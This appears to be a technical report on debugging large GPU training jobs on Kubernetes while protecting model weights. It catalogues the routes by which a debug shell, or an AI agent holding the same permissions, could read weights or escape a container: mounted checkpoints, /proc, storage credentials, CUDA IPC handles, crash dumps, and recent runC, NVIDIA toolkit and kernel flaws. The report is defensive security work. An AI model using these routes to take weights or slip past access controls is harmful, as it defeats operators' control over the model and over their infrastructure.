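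When Mycroft detects a stall, it uses py-spy to dump the Python stacks of every rank and collects the Flight Recorder logs. It then draws the ranks as a grid, with the same colour for identical stacks, so a stuck rank stands out. In one idle job, most ranks had stopped in the model's forward pass and a few in a broadcast. One was still in its data loader, and its neighbours in the broadcast were waiting for the data it had failed to load. If neither the stacks nor the logs explain a stall, the fault is probably inside the communication library, where Mycroft's own traces help.

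Mycroft detected 90% of problems within 15 seconds, and in about 60% of its analyses it identified the suspect GPUs within another 20 seconds. Over two months it registered 13,221 interruptions and ran 1,253 root-cause analyses, 705 of which traced the problem to a single network flow. Deng and colleagues couldn't calculate a false-alarm rate, because nobody knows the true cause of every interruption in production. They also say that finding deeper causes, such as a particular hardware fault or software bug, often still requires other tools or manual work.

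*ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Tencent that continuously collects stacks with its own version of py-spy, which runs in a sidecar beside each training job. A second component, which an environment variable loads into the trainer, records the start and duration of every GPU operation. A third times the main phases of each training step. ARGUS condenses the GPU records from 10 MB to 2.7 KB per rank and step, which is small enough to compare all ranks while the job runs. Tencent has used the system for over six months on a cluster of more than 10,000 GPUs. It slowed training by less than 2%, but Zhou and colleagues measured this on only 8 and 32 GPUs.

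In one job with about 4,000 GPUs, each training step suddenly took more than 200 seconds instead of four. ARGUS traced this to two small groups of ranks on which a compute-only phase took over two seconds, compared with 6 to 16 milliseconds elsewhere. Engineers removed the affected machines and the job returned to normal speed. The evidence was already in storage, so nobody had to open a shell on a node.

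In both systems, py-spy still has to attach to the trainer and read its memory, but a program with a fixed task holds the permission to do so, rather than the engineer.

### A helper that returns only stack traces

An operator who doesn't need a system as large as ARGUS can build a much smaller version. A helper program runs as a sidecar in the trainer's pod and accepts only requests for the trainer's current stacks. The helper takes no file path, memory address or command, and never returns local variables. The engineer's constrained shell sends the request over a local socket and gets back a list of functions, files and line numbers.

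One way to let the helper read the stacks is to give it SYS_PTRACE, which requires an exemption on clusters that enforce the baseline standard. The other way needs no capability. The helper runs with the trainer's user and group IDs, and the trainer names it at start-up as a process that may attach, which satisfies Yama at 1. The runtime's default seccomp profile allows the necessary calls on current kernels. As long as the trainer's user isn't root, this should comply even with the restricted standard that Ray's instructions conflict with. The drawback is that the helper can also read the trainer's files, whereas a helper with SYS_PTRACE and a different user ID can't read a checkpoint reserved for the trainer's user.

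The programs in the helper's image determine how its access can be used. If the image includes a shell, anyone allowed to use kubectl exec on the pod can open that shell and may get the helper's access. Leaving out the shell isn't enough if the image includes the ordinary py-spy program, because someone could use exec to start it with the option that prints local variables. It is safer to build the single function into the helper and to block exec into that container.

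Python stacks alone don't show where a thread is stuck inside NCCL, so the helper should include C++ functions too. The helper still can't show the value of a variable, such as the name of the file that a data loader is waiting for. Each request for stacks may pause the trainer, so frequent requests can slow it down, and the helper needs a rate limit.

### Profilers, GPU counters and the kernel log

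Nsight Systems normally starts the program it traces, so an engineer who opens a debug container after a job has slowed down is too late to use it on the trainer. Privileges are less of an obstacle than users tend to assume. In *Use nsight systems to profile cuda program in kubernetes pod*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, jianglei1212 got an error from the tool, and adding SYS_PTRACE, SYS_ADMIN and IPC_LOCK did not help. Sharing the host's process namespace cleared that error, but a missing library file then caused another. In reply, another user ran the profiler in a plain pod with no added privileges. That test only profiled a sleep command, so it shows that the tool can run there but not that every GPU feature works.

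Findings differ on how continuous use of Nsight affects training. Deng and colleagues found that its default GPU tracing lengthened a training step by less than 1%, from 1,116 to 1,125 milliseconds, but that also recording call stacks lengthened it to 1,900 milliseconds. When Zhou and colleagues left Nsight on permanently, training produced invalid numbers at the tenth step with 8 GPUs and hung with 32. Nsight therefore seems safest for short, planned sessions. It also may not help diagnose a hang. After Deng and colleagues shut down a network card, the Nsight traces were missing the affected operation on every GPU, so they didn't indicate which machine had failed.

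Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's tool for analysing single GPU operations, depends on GPU performance counters, which measure things like how busy the chip's arithmetic units are. NVIDIA's driver usually defaults to letting only administrators read these counters, which in a container requires SYS_ADMIN. An operator can lift the restriction with a driver option, but this applies to every user of the node. Since SYS_ADMIN grants many other powers, and few urgent faults need this much detail, counters are better collected on a test machine.

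The kernel log matters more in an incident, because the GPU driver writes its numbered error reports (Xid errors) to it. Most Linux distributions let only processes with the SYSLOG capability read the log, and the runtime's default seccomp profile also blocks the system call for processes that lack that capability. The log also covers the whole node, including other teams' pods. A program on the node can forward only the Xid lines, along with temperatures, clock speeds and memory errors, so the engineer doesn't need access to the GPU.

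Such metrics can mislead when they are the only evidence. In a Tencent job with about 10,000 GPUs, monitoring reported a dead network port on one of the slow machines, and the operations team scheduled a network repair. ARGUS's timings showed that only computation, not communication, was slow on those machines. Replacing the machines fixed the job immediately.

### Memory growth and crashes

A restricted shell can read a process's total memory use from /proc without passing the ptrace access check, and Kubernetes reports similar totals for each container. These totals are enough to confirm a leak and identify the growing process. To find the responsible code, an engineer needs a history of allocations. PyTorch can record one for GPU memory from inside the trainer, with sizes and call stacks but without the tensors' contents. Someone has to turn on this recording before the growth happens,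 and it also uses memory. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, PyTorch's general profiler, when left on permanently, accumulated data until the job ran out of memory.

After a crash, gdb reads the core dump instead of attaching to a process, so it doesn't need the missing capabilities. But whoever opens the dump has a copy of the trainer's memory. A fixed program can extract the call stacks from the dump and pass on only those. Python can also print the stacks of all threads when it crashes, which adds almost no overhead and is often enough.

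### What the shell keeps and what it loses

With only the shell, an engineer can still diagnose a mismatch between collectives or a crash that left a traceback, and can see that memory is growing, because the evidence is in saved records or public totals. Stuck Python threads, slow ranks, faulty GPUs and most network faults can be diagnosed only if a helper or a component of the job gathers the evidence. For slow ranks, that component must be running before the slowdown starts.

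Under these limits, an engineer can't improvise by setting a breakpoint in a live trainer, looking up a value that no tool recorded, or reading a job's GPU counters while it is misbehaving. If the existing records don't explain a fault, the team can either grant more privilege for a short time or restart the job with more detailed recording and hope the fault returns.

Good records can make that choice less common. In another of Tencent's jobs, with about 4,000 GPUs, training was slower than expected, but none of ARGUS's automatic checks raised an alarm because synchronisation had evened out the ranks' total times. An engineer noticed in the stored timings that one rank took about 173 milliseconds for a computation that took its peers 92. The detailed trace confirmed that this rank was slowing the others, and removing its machine restored the expected speed.

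## Can a constrained shell still read the weights?

A shell with the trainer's identity can usually read whatever the trainer reads, even if the operator has removed all of the shell's Linux capabilities. The trainer has to open checkpoints and use storage credentials, and neither Linux nor a storage service can distinguish it from a shell that presents the same user ID or token. A shell in a separate container, with a different user ID and no volumes or tokens, normally can't read the checkpoints or credentials. The GPU driver, however, keeps each process's GPU memory separate, even when the processes belong to the same user.

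### What the trainer's identity includes

Linux user and group IDs determine which files and processes the trainer can open. The trainer also has a Kubernetes service account, which often gives it access to cloud storage as well as the cluster. It uses the pod's network address, which some services accept as proof of identity.

A kubectl exec session starts inside the trainer's container, so it gets the container's capabilities and access to the trainer's checkpoints and credentials. An operator can take capabilities away from the shell by removing them from the container, but the checkpoints and credentials have to stay because the trainer needs them.

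A separate debug container lets the operator withhold most of these things, but it inherits the pod's user and group IDs unless the operator sets them explicitly. The pod in EnterpriseDB's example also sets an fsGroup, a group ID that Kubernetes gives to every container in the pod, including the debug container, so that they can share volumes. If somebody mounts the checkpoint volume in the debug container, the shell can read any checkpoint that the group may read, even under a different user ID.

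An ephemeral container has no volumes by default, but whoever creates it can request them. Merlevede published a script that copies the trainer's volume mounts into the request, and suggests extending it to copy the environment variables. The request can also fill a variable from any Secret (the Kubernetes object for passwords and keys) in the pod's namespace. According to *kubectl debug and ephemeral containers*, a hand-written request can set any security context. To be sure that a debug container has no volumes or tokens, an operator therefore needs an admission rule that rejects requests for them.

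### Checkpoints on disk

A constrained shell can read the weights most directly from a mounted checkpoint volume. It needs only read permission on the files, which a process with the trainer's user ID normally has. The operator can prevent this by keeping the volume out of the debug container, and can make the files readable only by the trainer's user in case somebody mounts it anyway. Mounting the volume read-only doesn't help, because copying a file only requires reading it.

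Anyone allowed to create pods in the trainer's namespace can often mount the trainer's checkpoint storage in a new pod. This includes anyone allowed to copy the trainer's pod with `kubectl debug`. The operator should restrict permission to create pods there, or have the cluster reject pods that mount checkpoint storage unless they belong to an approved job.

A shell that shares the trainer's process namespace can also reach these files through /proc, without mounting the volume, if it passes the kernel's read-mode ptrace access check and the filesystem permissions allow it. A shell with the trainer's user and group IDs normally passes both checks. Kubernetes' *Share Process Namespace between Containers in a Pod* warns that filesystem permissions are the only protection for secrets stored in files in a shared process namespace, which slightly overstates the risk because it omits the ptrace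 check.

The operator closes this route by giving the shell a different user and group and withholding SYS_PTRACE, SETUID and SETGID. If the shell must share the trainer's IDs, the operator needs an AppArmor or SELinux rule instead.

### Storage credentials

How well the operator can keep a storage credential from a debug shell depends on how the trainer receives it:

- A token file is available to any process that can read it. The operator should mount it only in the trainer's container and make it readable only by the trainer's user.
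- An environment variable also shows up in /proc, so it is safer to use a token file.
- A command-line argument has almost no protection. Any user who can see a process can normally read its arguments, so even a shell with a separate identity could find the credential. Operators shouldn't pass credentials this way.
- Some cloud platforms have a metadata service that gives a credential to any process that asks from the pod's network address. Changing the shell's user ID makes no difference. Standard Kubernetes network policies cover whole pods, so they can't block the debug container without also blocking the trainer. The operator can turn the service off for the pod and use a token file.

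The operator can also reduce what the trainer's credential allows. A trainer usually reads checkpoints only when it starts or recovers, and otherwise just writes them. If a separate loader handles the reading, the trainer's credential could allow it to add checkpoints but not read old ones. This takes some engineering, but it is one of the few measures that also limit a kubectl exec session.

### Host memory and shared memory

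The operator can protect weights in host memory by running the shell under different IDs from the process that holds them and withholding `CAP_SYS_PTRACE`. Setting Yama's `ptrace_scope` to 1 or 2 adds a further barrier. The shell also shouldn't have `CAP_BPF` and `CAP_PERFMON`, which together can be used to bypass the ptrace access check.

Weights in shared memory are easier to reach. Container runtimes usually give all the containers in a pod the same /dev/shm, the directory through which Linux programs share memory as files. A debug container can open weights placed there without mounting a volume or passing the ptrace access check, if the file permissions allow it.

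The runtime's default /dev/shm is often only 64 MB, so teams commonly mount a larger, memory-backed volume over it in the trainer's container. An ephemeral container doesn't receive that volume by default, so the volume protects the trainer's shared memory better than the default /dev/shm does. The operator should still make the files readable only by the trainer's user, and run the debug shell as a different, non-root user without DAC_OVERRIDE.

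### When one process can read another's GPU memory

Access to the same GPU doesn't by itself let one process read another's GPU memory. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) explains that each process using an NVIDIA GPU has its own GPU virtual address space. The driver sets up page tables for each process, and the GPU's hardware uses them to translate every address. NVIDIA's *Interprocess Communication* confirms that an address from one process isn't valid in another.

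To share GPU memory with another process, a process must export a handle, a small piece of data that identifies a block of its memory. The other process opens the handle and gets its own address for the same block. Many jobs do this routinely. NCCL can use such handles to move data between GPUs in one server, and some reinforcement-learning systems use them to pass updated weights from a training process to a serving process. Handles to the weights may therefore already exist on the node.

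A handle can also expose more memory than the allocation it was created for. CUDA may take small allocations from a larger block, and NVIDIA warns that opening a handle to one of them shares the whole block. It recommends sharing only allocations whose size is a multiple of 2 MiB.

Patil (2025), in *Kubernetes CUDA IPC*, tested what else this sharing requires on Kubernetes, with one container exporting memory and another opening it:

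| Arrangement | Process visibility needed | Privileged containers needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Two pods, older device plugin | Host's process namespace | Yes |
| Two pods, Dynamic Resource Allocation | Host's process namespace | No |
| One pod, older device plugin | Pod's shared process namespace, or the host's | Yes |
| One pod, Dynamic Resource Allocation | Pod's shared process namespace | No |

The device plugin is the established way to assign GPUs to containers, and Dynamic Resource Allocation is a newer one that lets containers share them. Under the plugin, the two pods received different physical GPUs, so the second couldn't open the first one's handle. Adding the SYS_ADMIN, MKNOD, DAC_OVERRIDE or SYS_RAWIO capability did not help, but making the containers privileged did. None of the setups needed the host's inter-process communication namespace, because the pods passed the handle through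 a file.

Patil tested cooperating containers, so the results show what sharing requires, not how well a trainer that isn't set up to share is protected. They also show that operators shouldn't rely on privileged mode being necessary, because Dynamic Resource Allocation removes that requirement. An ephemeral debug container that targets the trainer already has the process visibility that sharing requires. It lacks a handle, and it usually lacks a GPU because it can't request one under either system. A debug sidecar can request a GPU, so the operator should check its specification for such a request. Handles should be stored where only the trainer's user can read them.

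Permission to attach a debugger to the trainer is more dangerous than access to a GPU device file, because a debugger such as CUDA-GDB can then use the trainer's own access to GPU memory. The controls that protect host memory from debuggers therefore protect GPU memory too.

#### What device access alone permits

A shell that has the GPU's device files but no handle and no permission to attach can query the GPU's status, run its own programs on it and allocate free memory, but it can't read the trainer's allocations.

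A debugging program on the trainer's GPU could make the training job run out of memory, but it wouldn't get access to the weights. Vendor documentation can give a different impression. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* says there is no memory isolation between containers that take turns on a GPU, while Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE* lists address-space isolation among the protections of the same arrangement. NVIDIA and Google Cloud are probably using "isolation" to mean different things. Google Cloud adds that nothing limits how much memory each job takes, and the documentation for Kubernetes' GPU allocation driver explains the lack of isolation in the same way, saying that a container that allocates too much can affect the others.

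NVIDIA's other two sharing methods also separate address spaces. Multi-Instance GPU divides one GPU into as many as seven slices with dedicated memory. The Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several processes compute at the same time, and NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* describes their address spaces as fully isolated. MPS normally accepts only processes with the same user ID as its own. In its multi-user mode, all users' processes appear to come from root, and NVIDIA advises operators to check that they can safely disregard isolation between users before enabling this mode. Multi-user mode is therefore a poor choice for a node whose debug users shouldn't see the weights.

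An operator can set a GPU to exclusive-process mode, which lets only one process at a time compute on it. A program in a debug container then can't compute on the trainer's GPU. The operator should first test this with the real job, because some jobs run several processes on one GPU.

Lin and colleagues broke the isolation between processes by inducing memory errors on a workstation card with GDDR6 memory and error correction turned off. When they wrote, nobody had shown such an attack on server GPUs with high-bandwidth memory.

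#### How a debug container gets a GPU by accident

*Troubleshoot GPU visibility in pods*, from Anyscale, the company behind Ray, describes a pod that requested one GPU but could see all eight on its node. The usual causes are an image that sets the variable NVIDIA_VISIBLE_DEVICES to "all", a pod that requests no GPU, or a faulty device plugin. A debug container can easily meet the first two conditions, because many ready-made CUDA images set the variable and a debug container never requests a GPU.

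The control is to ignore the variable in unprivileged containers. Bottlerocket's *nvidia-container-runtime* lists this as the default on Bottlerocket, Amazon's operating system for container hosts. NVIDIA's *Container Device Interface (CDI) and Node Resource Interface (NRI) Plugin Support* recommends the variable only for containers that manage GPUs, such as monitoring agents. In many installations, these containers must select NVIDIA's runtime class, a setting that tells Kubernetes which runtime to use. The setting applies to the whole pod, so if the trainer's pod selects that class, its debug containers use it too.

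### Crash dumps

A GPU core dump can put the weights in an ordinary file. NVIDIA's driver doesn't create these dumps by default, but if an operator turns them on, they include all the memory regions that the driver can access, according to NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API*. *CUDA Core Dump* (2025), from the language-model serving project vLLM, estimates that a full dump can take hundreds of gibibytes for a large model.

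Unless the operator chooses a location, the driver names the dump after the host and process and normally writes it to the trainer's working directory, which may be on shared storage. A separate setting, off by default, lets users trigger a dump by writing to a named pipe. It should stay off on a production node, because anyone with write access to the pipe could create a copy of the weights.

vLLM recommends flags that leave GPU memory out of the dump to keep the file small. The same flags also keep out the weights. NVIDIA has another flag that records the details of the error without creating a dump file at all. The operator can fix these settings through environment variables in the pod's specification, because values set before CUDA starts take precedence over anything the program requests later.

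The flags don't cover host memory. By default, a GPU error that produces a GPU dump also aborts the trainer on the CPU, which can produce a CPU dump. NVIDIA has a flag to prevent the abort, but other crashes can still produce a CPU dump. The operator also has to disable CPU dumps or send them to a directory that only a fixed stack-extraction program can read.

### Debug endpoints

A debug endpoint is a network port through which the trainer reports its state or accepts instructions. A debug shell in the same pod can connect even to a port that the trainer opened only for local use. Running the shell under a separate user ID doesn't prevent this, because Linux doesn't check the caller's user ID when it connects to such a port.

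The danger depends on what the endpoint does. PyTorch's debug server mainly returns diagnostics, but a notebook server or remote debugger usually lets its user run code, and some serving programs have administrative functions for loading or saving weights. On a production node, the operator should turn such functions off or make the port require a secret that the debug container doesn't have. For a helper, a Unix socket file is a good alternative to a port, because the kernel checks the file's permissions when a process connects.

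### Running code as the trainer

Anyone who can run code with the trainer's identity can open its files and use its credentials. Code inside the trainer process can also read the weights in GPU memory, because a process needs no permission to read its own memory. It can then save them with functions that training software already has.

Like SETUID, SETGID and permission to attach, write access can let an engineer in a constrained shell read the weights. An engineer who can change the training script or a library that the trainer imports controls the trainer after its next restart. Write access to checkpoints can have the same result, because loading some older checkpoint formats can run code.

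The operator can keep the training code in a read-only image and load only checkpoint formats that contain nothing but data. The debug identity shouldn't be able to write to any directory from which the trainer loads code or configuration, and Python's remote debugging interface should be off. Permission to change the job's specification should be restricted as carefully as shell access, since it lets an engineer replace the trainer's command.

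### How much of the model one node holds

Some of these routes expose a small part of the model, and others expose all of it. A model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each has 2 TB of weights. If a job spreads them evenly over 1,024 GPUs, each GPU stores about 2 GB, and a node with eight GPUs stores about 16 GB, or 0.8% of the model. A mounted checkpoint normally contains all 2 TB, along with training state that can be several times larger than the weights.

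| Place | Weights there | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|
| One node, model spread over all 1,024 GPUs | About 16 GB | 0.8% |
| One node, eight copies spread over 128 GPUs each | 125 GB | 6.25% |
| One serving node with a full copy | 2 TB | 100% |
| A mounted checkpoint | 2 TB | 100% |

The second row shows the effect of replication. Training jobs often keep several copies of the model and give each copy different data. Each node then stores a larger share of the model, and 16 nodes together hold a complete copy.

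The 0.8% figure also applies only to a single moment. In fully sharded training, a common method, each GPU stores a small slice of the weights but temporarily collects each layer's full weights when it needs them. Over one training step, most or all of the model can pass through every node. A single memory dump would capture little of it, but a process that could read GPU memory throughout the step could capture far more.

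Hardware can also increase the share of the weights that a shell could read. In some newer systems, fast NVLink connections join GPUs in different servers, and NVIDIA's *Virtual Memory Management* describes memory that GPUs on several nodes can use over such connections. A process still needs an exported handle to map another node's memory. In a rack of 72 connected GPUs, the GPUs could share memory holding about 141 GB, or 7%, of the example model.

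Serving nodes need the strictest protection because a service usually keeps a complete model on one node or a small group of nodes to answer requests quickly. Operators often reduce the weights to one byte per parameter for serving, which brings the example down to 1 TB, small enough for eight GPUs with 192 GB each. A large service may run hundreds of these copies, and a shell on a node serving any of them is close to the whole model.

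Even on a training node, the small share of the weights is useful protection only if the shell's user can't repeat the session on other nodes. Kubernetes permissions commonly cover all pods in a namespace. In that case, an engineer who is allowed to open a shell next to one trainer can do the same on all 128 nodes, and an AI agent with the same permission could do so in parallel.

### Four settings

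The table applies the routes to four common ways of giving an engineer access. It assumes the trainer runs as an ordinary user and has checkpoints mounted. The debug containers target the trainer and have no volumes, Secrets or GPU of their own. The general-profile container runs as root. In the last column, the engineer has no shell and can only ask a helper for stack traces.

| Route | kubectl exec as the trainer | General-profile debug container | Restricted container with separate IDs | Fixed-function helper |
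|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mounted checkpoints | Open | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Trainer's files through /proc | Open | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Storage credentials | Open | Open | Closed, except arguments and metadata services | Closed |
| Host memory | Open with Yama at 0 | Open unless Yama is at 3 | Closed | Closed |
| Shared memory | Open | Open | Open only if other users may read it | Closed |
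| GPU memory | Closed unless it can attach or finds a handle | Open if it can attach | Closed | Closed |
| Crash dumps | Open if the trainer can read them | Open if the trainer can reach them | Closed unless other users may read them | Closed |
| Debug endpoints | Open | Open | Open unless they require a secret | Closed |
| Running code as the trainer | Open | Open | Closed unless an endpoint or writable code allows it | Closed |

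An engineer with kubectl exec in the trainer's container can read the weights. Yama may stop the session from copying the trainer's memory, but the session can still open the directory that holds a complete checkpoint. This could change if a separate service loaded and saved all the checkpoints and the trainer had no credential to read them. The session would then be limited mainly to what it could find in memory, dumps and endpoints.

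The general-profile container can normally read the weights too, because root with SYS_PTRACE and DAC_OVERRIDE can open the trainer's checkpoints through /proc. Setting a non-root user for the whole pod often doesn't help, since the debugger then has the same user ID as the trainer. The main exceptions are when the debugger runs as a different non-root user from the trainer, since the added capability then normally has no effect, and when an AppArmor or SELinux rule blocks access to the trainer.

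A restricted container normally can't read the weights if its user and group IDs are separate from the trainer's. For this to hold, the operator has to choose and enforce those IDs, since the restricted profile alone doesn't keep them separate. Admission rules must also keep out volumes and Secrets, credentials must not be available through arguments or a metadata service, and the debug endpoints must be closed or protected. This also assumes that the shell can't escape its container.

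The engineer's other permissions matter as much as the container's settings. An engineer who uses a restricted container but can also run kubectl exec on the trainer can still read the weights through exec. Kubernetes' default edit role makes this likely, because it allows exec but not the creation of ephemeral containers. If an operator adds permission for debug containers to that role, engineers keep exec and the container's restrictions don't protect the weights. The debugging role should leave out exec on trainer pods.

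With a fixed-function helper, the engineer can't read the weights, although the helper itself may be able to. Starting at the third of its five security levels, RAND includes interfaces that limit what authorised people can do with the weights. The helper meets that aim only if it returns nothing but stack traces and nobody can use exec to open a shell in its container. A flaw in the helper's code could give an attacker all of its access, but reviewing such a small program is much easier than predicting everything an engineer might type into a shell. If the engineer also has a shell for other work, the operator has to assess that shell separately.

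## How well does the container boundary hold on an accelerator node?

The container boundary will stop an engineer who uses only ordinary commands, but over the past two years researchers have repeatedly found flaws that let code in a container take control of the host. All the limits described so far depend on three pieces of host software. The Linux kernel enforces user IDs, capabilities and system-call filters, the container runtime sets them when it starts a container, and the GPU driver keeps each process's GPU memory separate. Anyone who uses a flaw in any of the three to gain root on the host can read the trainer's memory, checkpoints and credentials, whatever the operator removed from the container.

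### The extra privileged code

An accelerator node has a kernel and a container runtime, like an ordinary server, plus a large driver and the tools that connect containers to it. Lin and colleagues explain that NVIDIA's driver runs in kernel mode on the host. A container with the GPU's device files can send requests straight to the driver, so a mistake in how the driver handles them can be as serious as a mistake in Linux itself. Vulners' *CVE-2026-24194* describes one such mistake, a permission error in the driver's kernel-mode code that could give a user higher privileges.

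The attack that Lin and colleagues used to read other processes' GPU memory also gave them a root shell on the host. On the same workstation card, they made the GPU overwrite some of the driver's data in host memory. The IOMMU, hardware that restricts which parts of host memory a device can access, was on but didn't prevent this because the driver lets the GPU write to that data.

A debug container without a GPU normally can't reach the driver, which is a good reason not to give it one.

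### Flaws in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs, had serious flaws in 2024, 2025 and 2026. AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, describes the 2024 flaw as a race condition in which the toolkit checked something and used it a moment later. A specially built image could exploit that gap to reach the host's files. NVIDIA's first fix was incomplete, according to iThome's *容器逃逸*, a Taiwanese news page on container escapes. AVID lists a similar race condition from 2025.

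Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a different mistake, which the security company reported to NVIDIA in May 2025 and published in July. The toolkit's hooks run as root on the host while the runtime sets up a container, and one of them accepted settings from the container's image. Whoever built the image could therefore run code as root on the host. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) reports that another race condition became public on 1 July 2026. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* offers no practical workaround for it, so operators have to update.

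The flaws from 2024 and 2025 all require a malicious image, so the operator should allow only approved images for debug containers. Dropping the container's capabilities or adding a seccomp profile wouldn't have stopped these attacks, because both restrict only the container's processes, and the vulnerable code runs on the host with its own privileges.

User namespaces might have limited which host files a crafted image could read, because root in the container would have had an ordinary user ID on the host. They probably wouldn't have stopped the attack Wiz found, in which the attacker's code ran in the hook. vCluster's *NVIDIAScape* says the company's own isolation product blocked this attack. But the product combines user namespaces with seccomp filters and an emulated filesystem, so the result doesn't show that user namespaces alone would be enough.

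### Flaws in runC

In November 2025, runC, which creates the containers on many Kubernetes nodes, received fixes for three flaws. According to Sarai's *runc container breakouts via procfs writes* (2025), two of them let an attacker trick runC into giving a container write access to files under /proc that control the host's kernel. The third, CVE-2025-52881, let an attacker redirect runC's own writes to such files. All three attacks require a container with custom mounts, typically from an untrusted image. Sarai rates each flaw 7.3 out of 10 from runC's point of view, but expects a much higher score for systems such as Kubernetes.

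Dropping capabilities doesn't protect the /proc files, because root owns them and needs no capability to write to them. Running the container as a non-root user protects them, as long as the container also blocks privilege escalation. The restricted debugging profile does both.

CVE-2025-52881 is harder to contain because runC itself makes the write. Sarai recommends rootless containers, in which runC runs without root privileges, but Kubernetes nodes normally run it as root. The flaw could also make runC skip a container's AppArmor or SELinux label, so an operator who relied on that label to keep a debug shell away from the trainer would have lost this protection.

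The table gives severity on the standard CVSS scale, which runs to 10. The toolkit entries on capabilities, seccomp and user namespaces are inferences from how each flaw works.

| Flaw | What the attacker needs | Severity | Fixed in | Would dropped capabilities or seccomp block it? | Would user namespaces? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolkit, CVE-2024-0132 | A crafted image and the toolkit's default configuration | 9.0 | 1.16.2, incompletely | No | Perhaps in part |
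| Toolkit, CVE-2025-23359 | A crafted image and the toolkit's default configuration | 8.3 | 1.17.4 | No | Perhaps in part |
| Toolkit, CVE-2025-23266 | A crafted image | 9.0 | 1.17.8 | No | Probably not alone |
| Toolkit, CVE-2026-24260 | Low privileges and good timing | 8.5 | 1.19.1 | Probably not | Unclear |
| runC, CVE-2025-31133 and CVE-2025-52565 | Custom mounts | 7.3 each | 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 | No | Yes |
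| runC, CVE-2025-52881 | Custom mounts | 7.3 | 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3 | No | Mostly, but only if runC also runs without root |

GitLab lists a further runC flaw from 2026 but rates it only 3.3. Versions 1.3.6 and 1.4.3 fix it.

An older runC flaw put debugging sessions at risk. When an engineer ran a command in a container, the container's main process could trace the new process before runC had finished confining it, and possibly escape the container. In Prpič's *CVE-2016-9962 docker* (2017), a Red Hat bug report, the company's security staff at first thought containers without SYS_PTRACE were safe. Red Hat raised the severity in 2020 because the attack doesn't need that capability.

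### Kernel flaws that a plain shell can reach

An operator can control which images and mounts a debug container uses. Kernel flaws are harder to avoid, because an attacker may need only a shell. Nebula Security's *IonStack part II* (July 2026) describes one such flaw, GhostLock, which had been in Linux since 2011. Exploiting it requires no special privilege or kernel configuration, and the company's exploit escaped from a container 97% of the time. The flaw is in the futex code, which threads use to wait for each other, so a seccomp profile that blocked futex calls would break most programs.

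The Hacker News' *Exploit Released for Unpatched Ubuntu Linux Flaw Enabling Host-Root Container Escape* (2026) reports another container-escape flaw, CVE-2026-80521, in the code that cleans up after Unix sockets. It has a severity score of 7.8, and the default seccomp profiles allow the system calls that reach it. A custom profile could block Unix sockets, but then the shell couldn't use one to request stack traces from a helper.

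User namespaces probably wouldn't have stopped either exploit, since both corrupt the memory of the kernel that enforces the namespaces. They worked better against Copy Fail, the flaw that lets a process alter cached files. In a lab test for dragonsreach.it's *CVE-2026-31431* (2026), the kernel blocked an exploit from becoming root from a rootless container. Blocking this doesn't necessarily protect other containers that use the same cached file.

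Attackers also use old flaws. In June 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned of attacks through a kernel flaw published four years earlier, according to iThome.

### Stronger boundaries and what a debugger can still see

A debugger has to share something with its target. If an operator puts the trainer and the debugger inside one stronger boundary, the engineer can still make most diagnoses, but the boundary protects only the host and other jobs. Putting the debugger inside alone also protects the trainer, but then the engineer can't see the trainer's processes. Kubernetes applies user namespaces, gVisor and virtual machines to whole pods, so an ephemeral container always shares the trainer's boundary.

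#### User namespaces

If a pod has its own user namespace, SYS_PTRACE in a debug container covers only processes in the pod, which is enough for py-spy or gdb. Tools that depend on the BPF or PERFMON capability generally stop working, because the kernel normally accepts those capabilities only from the host's user namespace.

The job itself may be a bigger obstacle to using a user namespace. Kubernetes normally won't combine a user namespace with the host's network, which many training jobs use to reach fast network cards. Some network filesystems also don't support the ID mapping that mounted volumes need. Where neither problem applies, a user namespace is worth having. Sarai reports that the security policy of LXC, another container system, treats containers without one as fundamentally insecure.

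#### gVisor

gVisor, a container sandbox from Google, puts a second kernel between the container and Linux. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) describes its two parts: the Sentry, an ordinary program that carries out most system calls itself, and the Gofer, which handles files. Code in the container therefore reaches much less of the host's kernel, but its system calls are slower. Sandboxes that start from the same image may also share cached files, which can leak information through timing.

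For GPUs, gVisor forwards a limited set of requests to NVIDIA's driver on the host, so it protects the driver less well than it protects Linux. It also works only with certain driver versions.

An ephemeral container joins the trainer's sandbox, so the engineer can still list processes and read saved logs. But the Sentry only partly supports ptrace and doesn't support perf or bpftrace. Profilers on the host show the Sentry instead of the trainer's threads. GPU debuggers may send requests that gVisor doesn't forward, so teams should test each tool before they need it.

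#### Lightweight virtual machines

A lightweight virtual machine, or microVM, gives each pod its own kernel and uses processor hardware to separate the pod's memory from the host's. Wiz recommends at least one strong barrier of this kind for environments shared by several customers. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compared five products on measures such as how much of the host kernel they expose. Architecture differed clearly between microVMs, user-space kernels like gVisor's and ordinary containers, but not between products of the same type, so the choice of type affects architecture more than the choice of product does.

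GPUs complicate the use of virtual machines. The usual method, passthrough, gives a virtual machine a whole GPU and relies on the IOMMU to limit the memory that GPU can reach. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) calls this a weaker boundary and notes that cloud providers avoid direct passthrough for untrusted workloads. vCluster, which sells an alternative, also objects to the overhead and the difficulty of running the latest drivers. One advantage of passthrough is that the GPU driver runs inside the virtual machine, so a driver flaw no longer directly gives an attacker root on the host.

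An ephemeral container inside the virtual machine shares a kernel with the trainer, so an engineer can use nearly the same tools there as before, but a flaw in that kernel can still let someone in the shell read the weights. The engineer mainly loses visibility from the node, because the virtual machine appears as one process from a node debug pod and the driver writes its Xid errors to the virtual machine's own kernel log. Monitoring programs that read GPU metrics also have to move into the virtual machine.

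Running the debug session in a separate virtual machine protects the trainer better, but the engineer then has only saved records and whatever a helper returns over the network. This suits an AI agent that can work from those records.

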